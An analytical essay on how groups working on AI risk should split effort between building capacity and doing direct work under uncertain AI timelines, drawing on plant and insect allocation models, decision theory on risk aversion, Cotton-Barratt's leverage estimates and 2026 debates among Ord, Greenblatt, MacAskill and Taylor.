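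Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner using these forecasts therefore has to add back the possibility of a slowdown. Suppose that the five-year survival probability is 20 per cent without a slowdown and 90 per cent with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 25 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90, or 37.5 per cent. This makes the slow project worth 1.1, compared with 0.6 if the planner ignores the possibility of a slowdown.

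## Should a planner mix early and late work or switch between them?

A group that waits until its growth rate has fallen to the hazard rate can easily have a 50% chance of never doing any direct work. The obvious remedy is to have most people recruit and train while a few work on the problem itself. Not knowing the deadline isn't enough to justify this mixture, although people usually defend it on those grounds.

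Suppose the deadline in the capacity model with *g* = 0.25 is equally likely to be 4 or 16 years away. A planner who values direct work in proportion to the amount done should build capacity for twelve years and then do direct work for four, just as if the deadline were known to be in year 16. The group does about 80 units of direct work if the deadline is late and none if it is early, an average of about 40.

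Doing a little direct work before year 4, to be safe, would lower that average. A unit of effort spent on direct work just before year 4 yields one unit of work for certain. A unit spent on building yields a quarter of a unit of capacity, which has an even chance of surviving. If it survives, it does 29.6 units of work per unit of capacity, so building yields 3.7 units of work on average. This planner should do direct work before the early deadline only if that deadline is more than 86 per cent likely.

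The result holds for other deadline distributions too. The planner wants to maximise

expected work = ∫ *S*(*t*) *uk* d*t*

where *S*(*t*) is the survival probability and *uk* is the direct work done per year, as before. Effort counts in proportion, so at any moment either building or direct work is better, and everyone should do whichever it is. The two can stay level for a while only if the hazard rate happens to equal the growth rate, and then a mixture is no better than either alone.

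### When later units of work are worth less

Now suppose that returns diminish strongly, so that the value of a plan is ln(1 + total work). The first unit of work adds 0.69 and the eightieth about 0.01. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that a unit's chance of solving the problem is inversely proportional to the total work leads to a similar logarithm.

| Plan | Work done by year 4 | Work done by year 16 | Average work | Average of ln(1 + work) |
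|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work throughout | 4 | 16 | 10 | 2.22 |
| Build for 2 years, then direct work | 3.3 | 23.1 | 13.2 | 2.32 |
| Build for 12 years, then direct work | 0 | 80.3 | 40.2 | 2.20 |
| Half the group does direct work throughout, and half builds for 12 years first | 2 | 48.2 | 25.1 | 2.50 |
| Build until year 2, direct work until year 4, build until year 12, then direct work | 3.3 | 52.0 | 27.7 | 2.71 |

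If the whole group can switch only once, it should switch near year 2. This compromise is hardly better than never building at all, because a date early enough for the early deadline is ten years too early for the late one. The group does much better if it can go back to building once year 4 has passed. To do this, it only has to notice that the deadline hasn't come, so it doesn't need a better forecast.

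Even this best plan never mixes the two kinds of work at the same time. Because the possible dates are known exactly, the group does better before each one by building capacity first and then working with the larger capacity. But under this plan everyone has to change jobs three times, which real researchers and recruiters could not do without loss. A permanent half-and-half split avoids those changes and still scores 2.50, well above the best single switch.

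The four-stage plan gets 3.3 units of work done by year 4, but it does 31 per cent less work on average than building for twelve years. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the group. A group that started at a tenth of the size would do too little work for returns to diminish much, so it should build for about three and a half years and do direct work only in the last six months before year 4.

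### Insects and plants in seasons of uncertain length

Biologists have asked the same question about growing seasons that end at random, and their answers seem at first to conflict. Oster and Wilson claimed in 1978 that random variation "will always promote graded control", meaning that an insect colony should change gradually from raising workers to raising males and new queens. Mitesser and colleagues tested this with a colony model in which the end of the season varied from year to year. They measured success by the geometric mean of yearly output (the *n*th root of the product of *n* years' outputs), which ranks strategies in the same order as the average logarithm of output. This is the right measure when each year's offspring are the next year's parents, because one year with no offspring ends the line.

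Seasons in the model averaged 50 foraging days. When they were equally likely to last anywhere from 45 to 55 days, or from 40 to 60, a single abrupt switch was still best, though it came earlier than in a fixed season. A mixture became best only when the range widened to 35–65 days. With bell-shaped variation, a mixture became best at a smaller spread, with a standard deviation of 5.8 days.

An abrupt switch already gives the colony some protection against a short season. The colony raises only reproductives in its last eight days, so it still has some reproductives if the season ends a few days early. When season length varies more, the colony can restore this protection by switching sooner. Mixing helps only when a switch early enough to be safe would waste much of a long season.

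The best mixture also changes unevenly over time. In one run, Mitesser and colleagues assumed that the season would last at least 27 days. The colony did best by putting nearly 30 per cent of its resources into reproductives just before day 27, cutting that share to about 15 per cent, and then raising it to 100 per cent by the end. The four-stage plan in the table has a similar burst of direct work before year 4.

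Two other results also apply to human planners. Lengthening the average season without changing the variation around it did not affect whether the colony should mix. A wider range of possible deadlines can therefore be a reason to mix, but a more distant deadline is not. Fast-growing colonies also have shorter reproductive phases, which give them less built-in insurance, so they should start mixing at lower levels of variation.

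In models of annual plants, mixing is easier to find. King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, considered a plant that can put its energy into leaves, which capture more energy, or into seeds. The season is equally likely to end at any time up to a maximum *T*, and the plant's success is the average logarithm of its seed yield. *Solving Singular Control Problems in Mathematical Biology, Using PASA* (2020) restates their solution. Measured in growth times (units of 1/*g*), the plant should grow leaves and seeds together for a while if *T* is more than about 3.35. During that period, the share of energy going to seeds at time *t* is

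1 / (*T* − 1 − *t*)

and for the last 2.79 growth times the plant should make only seeds.

Suppose that a group has *g* = 0.25, so that a growth time is four years, and that the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next twenty years. The best plan then depends on how the planner values work. A planner who values the logarithm of total work should begin with about thirteen months of direct work, because having done none counts as infinitely bad. The group should then put 27 per cent of its effort into direct work, raise this gradually to 56 per cent by late in year nine, and do only direct work after that. A planner who values every unit of work equally should build for twelve years and then switch abruptly to direct work, despite a 60 per cent chance that the deadline comes first.

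Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found the same contrast. Maximising expected yield leads to an abrupt switch even when the environment varies at random, while maximising the expected logarithm of yield leads to a long period of mixed growth. The mixed plan has a lower average yield, but the yield varies less and the plants are less likely to die out.

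That explains why some plant models produce mixing and others don't, but Mitesser and colleagues used the logarithm too. The remaining difference comes mostly from how wide the range of season lengths is compared with the growth time. The growth time in their model is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 days, so 3.35 growth times is about 22 days. They found an abrupt switch with a 20-day range and a mixture with a 30-day range. The agreement is only rough, since the plant model leaves out deaths, but it suggests that both sets of results follow the same rule.

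*Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) extended the rule to other ways of valuing yield. If value rises in proportion to yield, or faster, the plant should switch at most once. If returns diminish, mixing is guaranteed to be better once the range is wide enough. The width that guarantees this is about 2.7 growth times when value is the square root of yield, 3.35 when it is the logarithm, and 5.8 when it is minus one over the square of yield. A very risk-averse plant needs more uncertainty before mixing is guaranteed to be better, because it can protect itself by switching to seeds early and staying with them. In the simulations, mixing disappeared at both extremes, with the least risk-averse plants switching abruptly late and the most risk-averse switching abruptly early.

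The uncertainty about AI is very large by these standards. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval from March covers at least 23 years, or nearly six growth times for a field with *g* at 0.25, and Ord's is much wider. With logarithmic returns, both look wide enough to favour mixing, though the plant model is only a guide because neither distribution is flat. At 10 per cent growth, the threshold for mixing rises to about 34 years, and Kokotajlo's interval may be shorter than that.

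### Reasons to mix that don't depend on the deadline

The logarithm in these models applies to the total amount of direct work. Returns can also diminish within each kind of work in a given year, because the best recruits join first and the most promising research projects run out. A mixture is then best even when everyone knows the deadline. Suppose a year's direct work is worth 2√*x* and a year's building is worth √*y*, where *x* and *y* are the effort spent on each. The best split is 80 per cent direct work and 20 per cent building. If the deadline moves later and building becomes twice as valuable, the best split becomes half and half. With constant returns, the same news would either change nothing or move everyone to building at once. A funder who sees diminishing returns should therefore expect news about the deadline to shift budgets by degrees.

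Differences between people are another reason to mix. A researcher might produce 10 units of value through direct work or 4 by recruiting, while an organiser might produce 3 through direct work or 9 by recruiting. Together they produce 19 if each does what they are best at and 13 if both do the same thing. A new forecast would have to change the value of recruiting a lot before either of them should change jobs.

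Small contributors should usually not mix, even when the field as a whole should. In the earlier example, the deadline falls in year 4 or year 16, and the whole field's work has logarithmic returns. If everyone else builds for twelve years, nobody else will have done any direct work by year 4. A small donor who pays for direct work until then, and joins the builders afterwards, adds about 4.5 times as much value as one who builds from the start. If everyone else does direct work throughout, a donor who builds for twelve years adds 2.7 times as much as one who joins them. The donor's own money is too small to make returns diminish, so all of it should go to whichever work the field has neglected.

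In his interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly recommends that governments and the safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, but says individuals needn't hedge across all of them. His Forethought essay distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. He thinks people who already work on the AI transition hedge strongly and may have moved on to betting, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the full portfolio contains. The small donor faces the same difficulty, since the best choice depends on what everyone else is doing.

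The case for mixing depends on half as much work being worth at least half as much, which is false for some problems. If a technical problem takes 60 units of work and anything less is wasted, the twelve-year building plan is the only one of the five in the table that can solve it, and it has an even chance of doing so. If the problem takes 3 units, the four-stage plan solves it under either deadline, while the twelve-year plan solves it only under the late one. A planner who hedges should check that each part of the portfolio is large enough to solve a problem.

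### Is achieving nothing especially bad?

Some planners would still hedge if none of these reasons applied, because they can't bear the thought of twelve years' preparation coming to nothing. The models of plants and insects seem to support them, since a preference for the geometric mean implies a strong aversion to zero. Koshkin and colleagues explain that natural selection favours that aversion when a single frost kills all the plants, which makes the geometric mean the right measure. If plants die independently, perhaps because animals graze on some and miss others, the ordinary average is the right measure because the survivors' seeds make up for the losses.

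Everyone working on AI risk faces the same deadline, much as all the plants in a field face the same frost, but missing the deadline has a different effect. Next year's plants grow from this year's seeds, so yields multiply from year to year, and one year with no yield wipes out all the earlier gains. A risk that can strike only once doesn't multiply results across years in this way. A group that has finished nothing by an early deadline has failed to lower the risk, but it hasn't reduced anybody's chance of survival to zero.

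Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody does anything. A patient plan would lower it by 10 percentage points if the deadline is late and not at all if it is early. A hedged plan would lower it by 4 points in either case. If the two deadlines are equally likely, the overall chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent under the patient plan and 16 per cent under the hedged one. Catastrophe is therefore more likely under the hedged plan, even though that plan reduces the risk whichever deadline turns out to be right. These percentages already include any diminishing returns, so a planner who adds a further penalty for achieving nothing counts those diminishing returns twice.

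When the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe, anyone who prefers survival should choose the plan that makes it more likely, however cautious they are. Fear of catastrophe therefore doesn't justify the hedged plan. A planner who chooses it must instead be averse to the risk of personally making no difference. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out that people with this aversion shouldn't work on extinction risk at all, since one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing the outcome.

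Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, the desire for the world to be better. It can lead people to choose an option that is worse by any reasonable standard. Suppose the world will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A steady project would add 9 in both cases. A rescue project would add 20 if the world would otherwise be worth 0, and nothing if it would be worth 10. The world ends up at 9 or 19 with the steady project and at 10 or 20 with the rescue project, so the rescue project is plainly better. But someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose the steady project, because the rescue project has an even chance of adding nothing.

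Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. If a thousand groups each choose a certain gain of 9 over an independent 50% chance of gaining 20, they gain 9,000 in total. If they all take the chance, they gain about 10,000, with very little risk of a much lower total. Groups that share a deadline can't spread their risk this way, but they can specialise so that some of them will have finished their work whenever the deadline comes.

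A more serious defence of caution is that choices made on behalf of others should be highly risk-avoidant by default, especially when they mainly affect future people. Lara Buchak has argued for this principle, as the philosopher Mogensen reports. If the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, the principle still recommends the plan that makes survival more likely. It can change the ranking of plans when survival might turn out well or badly, but then it may not support risk reduction at all. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew shows that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes implies that people should hasten human extinction, because a surviving humanity might have a terrible future. Pettigrew doesn't say whether to accept that conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it. Either way, a planner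 can't adopt the principle just to justify a few early projects.

There are better practical reasons for wanting early results. Donors may leave a movement that has nothing to show after ten years, and people who have never done direct work may be bad at training others to do it. A planner can include both effects in the growth and drop-out rates. If *g* is 0.25, and 5 per cent of members leave each year when the group only builds but 2 per cent leave when it puts a tenth of its effort into direct work, the group grows at 20 per cent a year without direct work and 20.5 per cent with it. In that case, direct work makes the group grow faster, in addition to any effect it has on the risk.

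## Should early deadlines count for more than their probability?

A small donor's money does more good when spent on direct work before an early deadline if everyone else is still building capacity. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to argue that early deadlines may deserve more effort than their probability alone justifies. The argument depends on leverage, the expected impact of a unit of effort if a given deadline is the true one. If leverage is three times as high for an early deadline as for a late one, a 20 per cent chance of the early deadline counts for as much as a 60 per cent chance of the late one.

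### Why a unit of work may be worth more when time is short

If the deadline is early, only people who already work on the problem or start very soon can help, because later recruits and newly worried governments will arrive too late. Less total work will then have gone into the problem, and because returns diminish, an extra unit of work adds more when the total is small. The argument depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, it wouldn't matter that nobody else could have done the work, because a researcher-year would lower the risk by the same amount whether it was one of a hundred or one of ten thousand.

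Cotton-Barratt compared two cases for the arrival of roughly human-level AI. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant between 20 and 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving the safety problem rises with the logarithm of *R*, the total work done on it by the deadline, which makes the value of an extra unit proportional to 1/*R*. If *P* is the probability of each case and *N* is the relevance of today's work to it, then

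value of soon work / value of later work = (*P*soon / *P*later) × (*N*soon / *N*later) × (*R*later / *R*soon)

The relevance term accounts for nearsightedness, since people today have a better idea of what would help if AI came soon than if it came later. The probability of the later case also has to account for the chance that another catastrophe happens first.

To fill in the formula, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked. By their median estimates, the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and the total work in the later case was 10 times as large. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives about 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the soon case had less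 than a one in five chance of being true.

The last of these ratios is easy to overestimate, because the formula uses the average of 1/*R*, not the average of *R*. Suppose the later case will receive either twice or fifty times as much work as the soon case, with equal probability. The average of *R* is then 26. But an extra unit of work in the later case is worth either a half or a fiftieth as much as in the soon case, which averages 0.26, so the right ratio is 1/0.26, or a little under 4. Extra work matters most in futures where few other people took up the problem, and some of those futures have late deadlines.

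### When today's work makes the field grow

This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model in which work done today leads to more work later. In this model, the total amount of work grows exponentially, and raising it by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that increase raises the chance of success by the same amount whenever the deadline comes.

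The size of the future field therefore does not affect the comparison, but the amount of work each case has already received does. If people have done 10 researcher-years of work on the soon case and 30 on the later one, an extra researcher-year raises the first total by 10 per cent and the second by about 3 per cent. The researchers' median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work. The value ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later case is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon case.

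Cotton-Barratt chose two models that err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second model assumes that growth comes mostly from work already done and never levels off. He thought both assumptions unrealistically favoured the later case. In a field that is near its maximum size, or that grows mainly because AI is in the news, an extra researcher today adds much less to the later total, so the first model is the better guide.

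The type of work also affects which model applies. A technical fix that attracts nobody to the field fits the first model, while a demonstration that persuades computer scientists to join fits the second. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work for the later case is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it with that in mind. His conclusion agrees with the usual claim about long deadlines, although he reached it by asking which deadline to prepare for.

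### How far can the estimates be trusted?

| Quantity | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon relative to later | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon relative to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later relative to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later relative to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

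The researchers discussed the probabilities as a group before estimating them, but estimated the other quantities without discussion. The first model gives a value ratio of 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every quantity and 153 with the highest. Probably none of the researchers held all the extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The researchers also worked at the same institute and talked to one another, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the spread of their answers.

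He was more confident in a more modest conclusion, that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity to help in one case is therefore often better than a typical opportunity in the other. A ratio of 3.3 is not a good enough reason for a funder to drop an excellent project for a late deadline.

The estimates are also out of date. The twenty years from 2015 end in 2035, and Ord's current forecast implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of transformative AI by then and a similar chance over the following fifty years. That would raise the probability ratio from 0.22 to about 1. If nothing else had changed, both models would now favour the soon case, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the other ratios must have changed too, since the field has grown a lot and much of its work concerns today's language models, which matter most if the deadline is early.

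Cotton-Barratt described his 20-year cut-off as somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to choose their own. With a cut-off of five years, Ord's forecast gives a probability ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, close to the 2015 median. Greenblatt's forecast of fully automated AI research gives a ratio of about 1.

Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would give early deadlines enough attention without a model to correct them. People prefer problems that are close and concrete, which favours early deadlines, but they hate to look silly. If someone prepares for a deadline that has a 1 per cent chance and it doesn't come, people will usually think in hindsight that the chance was close to zero. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger, and it is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look wasted.

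### Where the logarithm comes from

In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt explained why he expected returns to be logarithmic. Suppose that a problem gives way once total work reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. If the lowest plausible threshold is *x*, the highest is *y*, and each doubling in between is equally likely to contain the true one, then *R* units of work will be enough with probability

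ln(*R*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

and an extra unit adds 1 / (*R* × ln(*y*/*x*)). For example, the threshold might be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. A field that does 100 researcher-years of work then has a 25 per cent chance of success, and one that does 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points in the smaller field and 0.011 in the larger one.

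*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same formula to show that extra work is less likely to be decisive when the difficulty is more uncertain. If the range of possible thresholds covers eight orders of magnitude instead of four, an extra unit of work is worth half as much. Cotton-Barratt left this effect out of his main comparison because it would rarely change the ratio between two risks by more than a factor of two. The effect may slightly favour early deadlines, since people know more about the AI systems they would have to make safe by then.

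*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reports that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their numbers grew roughly exponentially, which is some evidence for logarithmic returns in mathematics. One reader warned that the logarithm is essentially a way to express ignorance, and that anyone who understands a problem's structure can do better. When COVID appeared, for example, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

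Cotton-Barratt describes a similar problem that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. If the field can do only 800 units before an early deadline, an extra unit is worthless. If it can do 1,100, only 100 units are left for the unknown part, and an extra unit is worth ten times as much as it would be in a field that does 2,000. If value were simply logarithmic in total work, the extra unit would be worth less than twice as much. A fixed amount of required work can therefore make an early deadline either hopeless or an especially good target, depending on whether the field will do more than that amount in time.

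There may also be a slow but reliable solution that takes 100,000 units. If a late deadline leaves enough time for it, the world will probably solve the problem anyway, and extra work matters only if the deadline is early.

### When an early deadline looks hopeless

Many people think of success as an S-shaped curve, on which effort achieves little at first, a lot in the middle and little again near the end. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the AI safety research institute MIRI, illustrates this with a company that makes drones for buying and selling goods. The company's head doesn't take security seriously, and a security expert puts the odds against success at a million to one. Good advice might make success five times as likely, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to one, a chance that rounds to 0.0 per cent. If the company had a 15 per cent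 chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30 or 80 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt's first model needs only one more term to allow for this. Let *C* be the chance of success without the extra unit of work. If each 1 per cent increase in total work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, an extra unit adds an amount proportional to *C*(1 − *C*)/*R*. The value ratio of 3.3 should then be multiplied by

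*C*soon(1 − *C*soon) / [*C*later(1 − *C*later)]

| Chance of success if the deadline is soon | Chance of success if it is later | Value of soon work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.3 |
| 15% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.01 |

If the later case has a 50 per cent chance of success, the earlier case is still the better target as long as its chance is above about 8 per cent.

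This term also accounts for the opposing view that riskier cases deserve more attention because there is more to gain. Forethought points out that if a late deadline means lower risk, there is less risk to remove. In the formula, 1 − *C* is the remaining risk, and *C* reflects how close the field is to success. When the risk is 99.9 per cent, there is plenty to remove in principle, but *C* is so small that hardly any of it can be removed in practice.

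In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney connects the two views to how worried a planner is overall. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early deadlines, and Delaney calls concentrating on these "firefighting". For example, suppose an early deadline is 20 per cent likely and carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a late one carries a 5 per cent chance. The early deadline then accounts for 60 per cent of the total risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may decide that survival depends on a late deadline and prepare for that. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's term for counting on the few cards that could still win the game.

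MIRI's security expert would be wary of the second approach. An investor in the drone company proposes assuming that the expert is wrong, because otherwise there is no way to win. The expert replies that such assumptions build up very fast. For example, a planner who assumes a late deadline (40 per cent likely), a cooperative government (30 per cent) and an easy technical problem (30 per cent) is preparing for less than 4 per cent of possible futures, if the three are independent.

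A planner would also have to be very sure that the early case is hopeless before ignoring it. If the early case is equally likely to be hopeless or to have a 15 per cent chance of success, the value ratio falls only from 1.7 to about 0.8. Uncertainty about where the curve is steep smooths it out, which is how Cotton-Barratt arrived at the logarithm.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes an S-shaped curve in its model of a funder trying to make AI safe. The funder starts with $4 billion, and the paper also calculates the chance of success for larger and smaller budgets. Going from $4 million to $40 million raised the chance by 1.3 percentage points, and the next three tenfold increases raised it by about 5, 22 and 35 points. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would have raised it by the same amount.

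Each tenfold increase in the budget still cut the average gain per dollar, but by a factor of between two and six, rather than the factor of ten a logarithm would give. Replacing the 10 in Cotton-Barratt's first model with those factors gives a value ratio of about 0.7 to 2, so most of the advantage of the soon case could disappear. This adjustment is rough because Cook and Corlouer's results average over many possible deadlines and rest on their own guesses about costs and difficulty.

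Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AI soon should rarely save money for a late deadline. Saving makes sense only if the chance of success is low now but would rise steeply at a level of preparation the funder can reach within a few decades. The funder must also have a low discount rate, and influence over AI development must either stay affordable or matter little.

### The five-year project with leverage included

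Leverage can change the choice between direct work and the five-year project that produces 3 units of value if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise. If direct work is worth 1 unit under any deadline, it is the better choice only when a deadline within five years is more than two thirds likely. But suppose direct work is worth 3 units if the deadline comes that early, because few other people will have contributed by then. If *q* is the probability of the early deadline, the expected value of direct work is 3*q* + (1 − *q*), and that of the project is 3(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.4, so direct work is the better choice when the early deadline is more than 40 per cent likely.

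For a project that is *m* times as good as direct work when it finishes in time, and an early leverage of λ, the threshold is

(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 1 + λ)

A project with a tenfold advantage would still be the better choice until the early deadline was 75 per cent likely, compared with 90 per cent without the extra leverage.

With equal leverage, the threefold project beat direct work on all three forecasts in the spring of 2026. With a leverage of three, it still wins on Ord's forecast, by 2.4 to 1.4, but loses on Greenblatt's by 2 to 1.5 and on Kokotajlo's by at least as much. Direct work would need a leverage above 8 to win on Ord's forecast, but only above 2 on Greenblatt's. If a more worried planner put the chance of a deadline within five years at 65 per cent, the project would still win narrowly with equal leverage, by 1.05 to 1, but direct work would win by 2.3 to 1.05 with a leverage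 of three.

A leverage of three is plausible if the field will grow regardless of what the planner does. At 21 per cent a year, the total work ever done triples in about six years, so with logarithmic returns a deadline six years earlier has three times the leverage. At 40 per cent a year, the tripling takes a little over three years. If the growth depends on today's work, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, much of the earlier deadline's advantage disappears.

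A planner should also check that the value estimates don't already include leverage. The technical project in the earlier comparison with a training programme was worth 8 with an early deadline and 1 with a late one, so tripling the 8 would count the advantage twice. People working on AI risk still disagreed in 2026 about whether early deadlines offer more leverage or less. If an early deadline offered a third as much leverage as a late one, instead of three times as much, direct work would beat the five-year project only when the early deadline was more than 86 per cent likely.

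## Do short timelines to transformative AI offer more leverage?

Giving early deadlines three times the leverage of late ones changed the choice between direct work and a five-year project under two of the three forecasts. Nobody has measured that leverage, and people who advise on AI careers and grants disagreed about it in 2026. They use "short timelines" for futures in which transformative AI arrives within a few years, and "long timelines" for those in which it takes a decade or more.

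Ord worried that specialists pay too little attention to long timelines. In January 2026, in the EA Forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, he proposed the statement "EAs [effective altruists] aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines." He said he would make the same complaint even if the community's median date were right, because half of the probability lies beyond the median and too little work prepares for that half. In *Broad Timelines*, which he posted on the EA Forum in March, he argued that the world does too little about AI that comes early, while the people who care most about the AI transition may be neglecting projects that need five or more years.

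In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, and of preparing for the period when society is least ready. But he objects to blanket advice that people should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt answered Ord on the EA Forum. He agreed with many of the essay's points but still thought that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines. One reason was that he saw an even chance of AI research being fully automated within five years. He also thought that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, and they can aim their work better because less will change before it arrives. He also expects more danger if it comes soon, and thinks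 that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier futures. Finally, he expects people to think more practically about a problem that is close.

The weight a deadline deserves depends on its probability multiplied by its leverage. If a deadline within five years has three times the leverage of a later one, it deserves 75 per cent of the weight on Greenblatt's forecast (0.5 × 3 against 0.5 × 1) and 43 per cent on Ord's (0.2 × 3 against 0.8 × 1). Ord could therefore agree with Greenblatt about leverage and still give more than half of the weight to later deadlines.

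The argument from higher risk is less secure than the argument from neglect, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the former depends on his own view of how large the risk is. If people have almost no chance of success when AI comes soon, more danger makes those futures harder to improve.

He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Suppose one project is worth 10 if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late, while another is worth 2 if early and 10 if late. At even odds, the first has an expected value of 7.5 and the second 6. If the second project also kept half its value when AI came early, they would tie. The asymmetry seems right for training, since a student who is only halfway through a doctorate when AI arrives can't do much with it. It is weaker for technical research, where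 a fix for today's models may be useless once a different kind of system replaces them.

Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines usually does little harm if powerful AI arrives late. One reader doubted this, because AI companies justify working at the frontier by saying that powerful AI is near, and then push the frontier forward. That harm would remain even if powerful AI took a long time to arrive.

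Short-timeline and long-timeline work are also less distinct than either side's advice suggests. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) raises the possibility that people could begin slow research now and AI agents could finish it within a couple of years. Jurkovic replied that this calls for somewhat different priorities. For example, either the humans in charge or the agents themselves would have to choose to pursue that research.

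Greenblatt focuses on short timelines but also supports capacity-building. In another comment, he described community building among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, as "pretty underdone" and wanted more funding for retreats. He values the flexible, committed people who often enter the field that way. A retreat can change what somebody does the following month, so it may have a short lead time even though it counts as early-stage work.

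### What is a future without AI takeover worth?

In a research note for Forethought two months before Ord's essay, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned whether short timelines have more leverage at all. They accept that short-timeline futures are more neglected and probably more dangerous. But preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world goes well, and how well it goes may also depend on when AI arrives.

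They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Most of the progress after that would probably come from better software, so it would be fast, and one company or government might get far ahead of the others. The safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well in time.

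If automation comes by the end of 2035, AI at the early-2026 level will have had a decade to spread, and governments and companies will be more used to it. The United States would probably still lead, though China might. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, so people might have plenty of human-level AI labour before much stronger AI existed. The safety community would have had almost twenty more years to learn and save, but it might find little worth funding if the most important work had moved to China.

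MacAskill and Taylor distinguish takeover impact, which comes from making a takeover less likely, from trajectory impact, which comes from improving the future if there is no takeover. Preventing a coup carried out with AI is an example of the second. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover, and let *K* be the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, they write the gain from an action as

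(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

with 0 for the values without the action and 1 for the values with it. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. A funder who compares only how far each project lowers the risk of takeover is leaving out *K*₀ and the whole second term.

To estimate *K* for each date, they assume that almost all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a nearly ideal outcome, and that four kinds of failure would each rule that out. They then multiply together the chances of avoiding each failure.

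| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
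| Value of the future, *K* | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Values count as good enough here if their holders would arrive at nearly the best values after careful reflection. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the printed 0.14, but this doesn't change how the dates rank.

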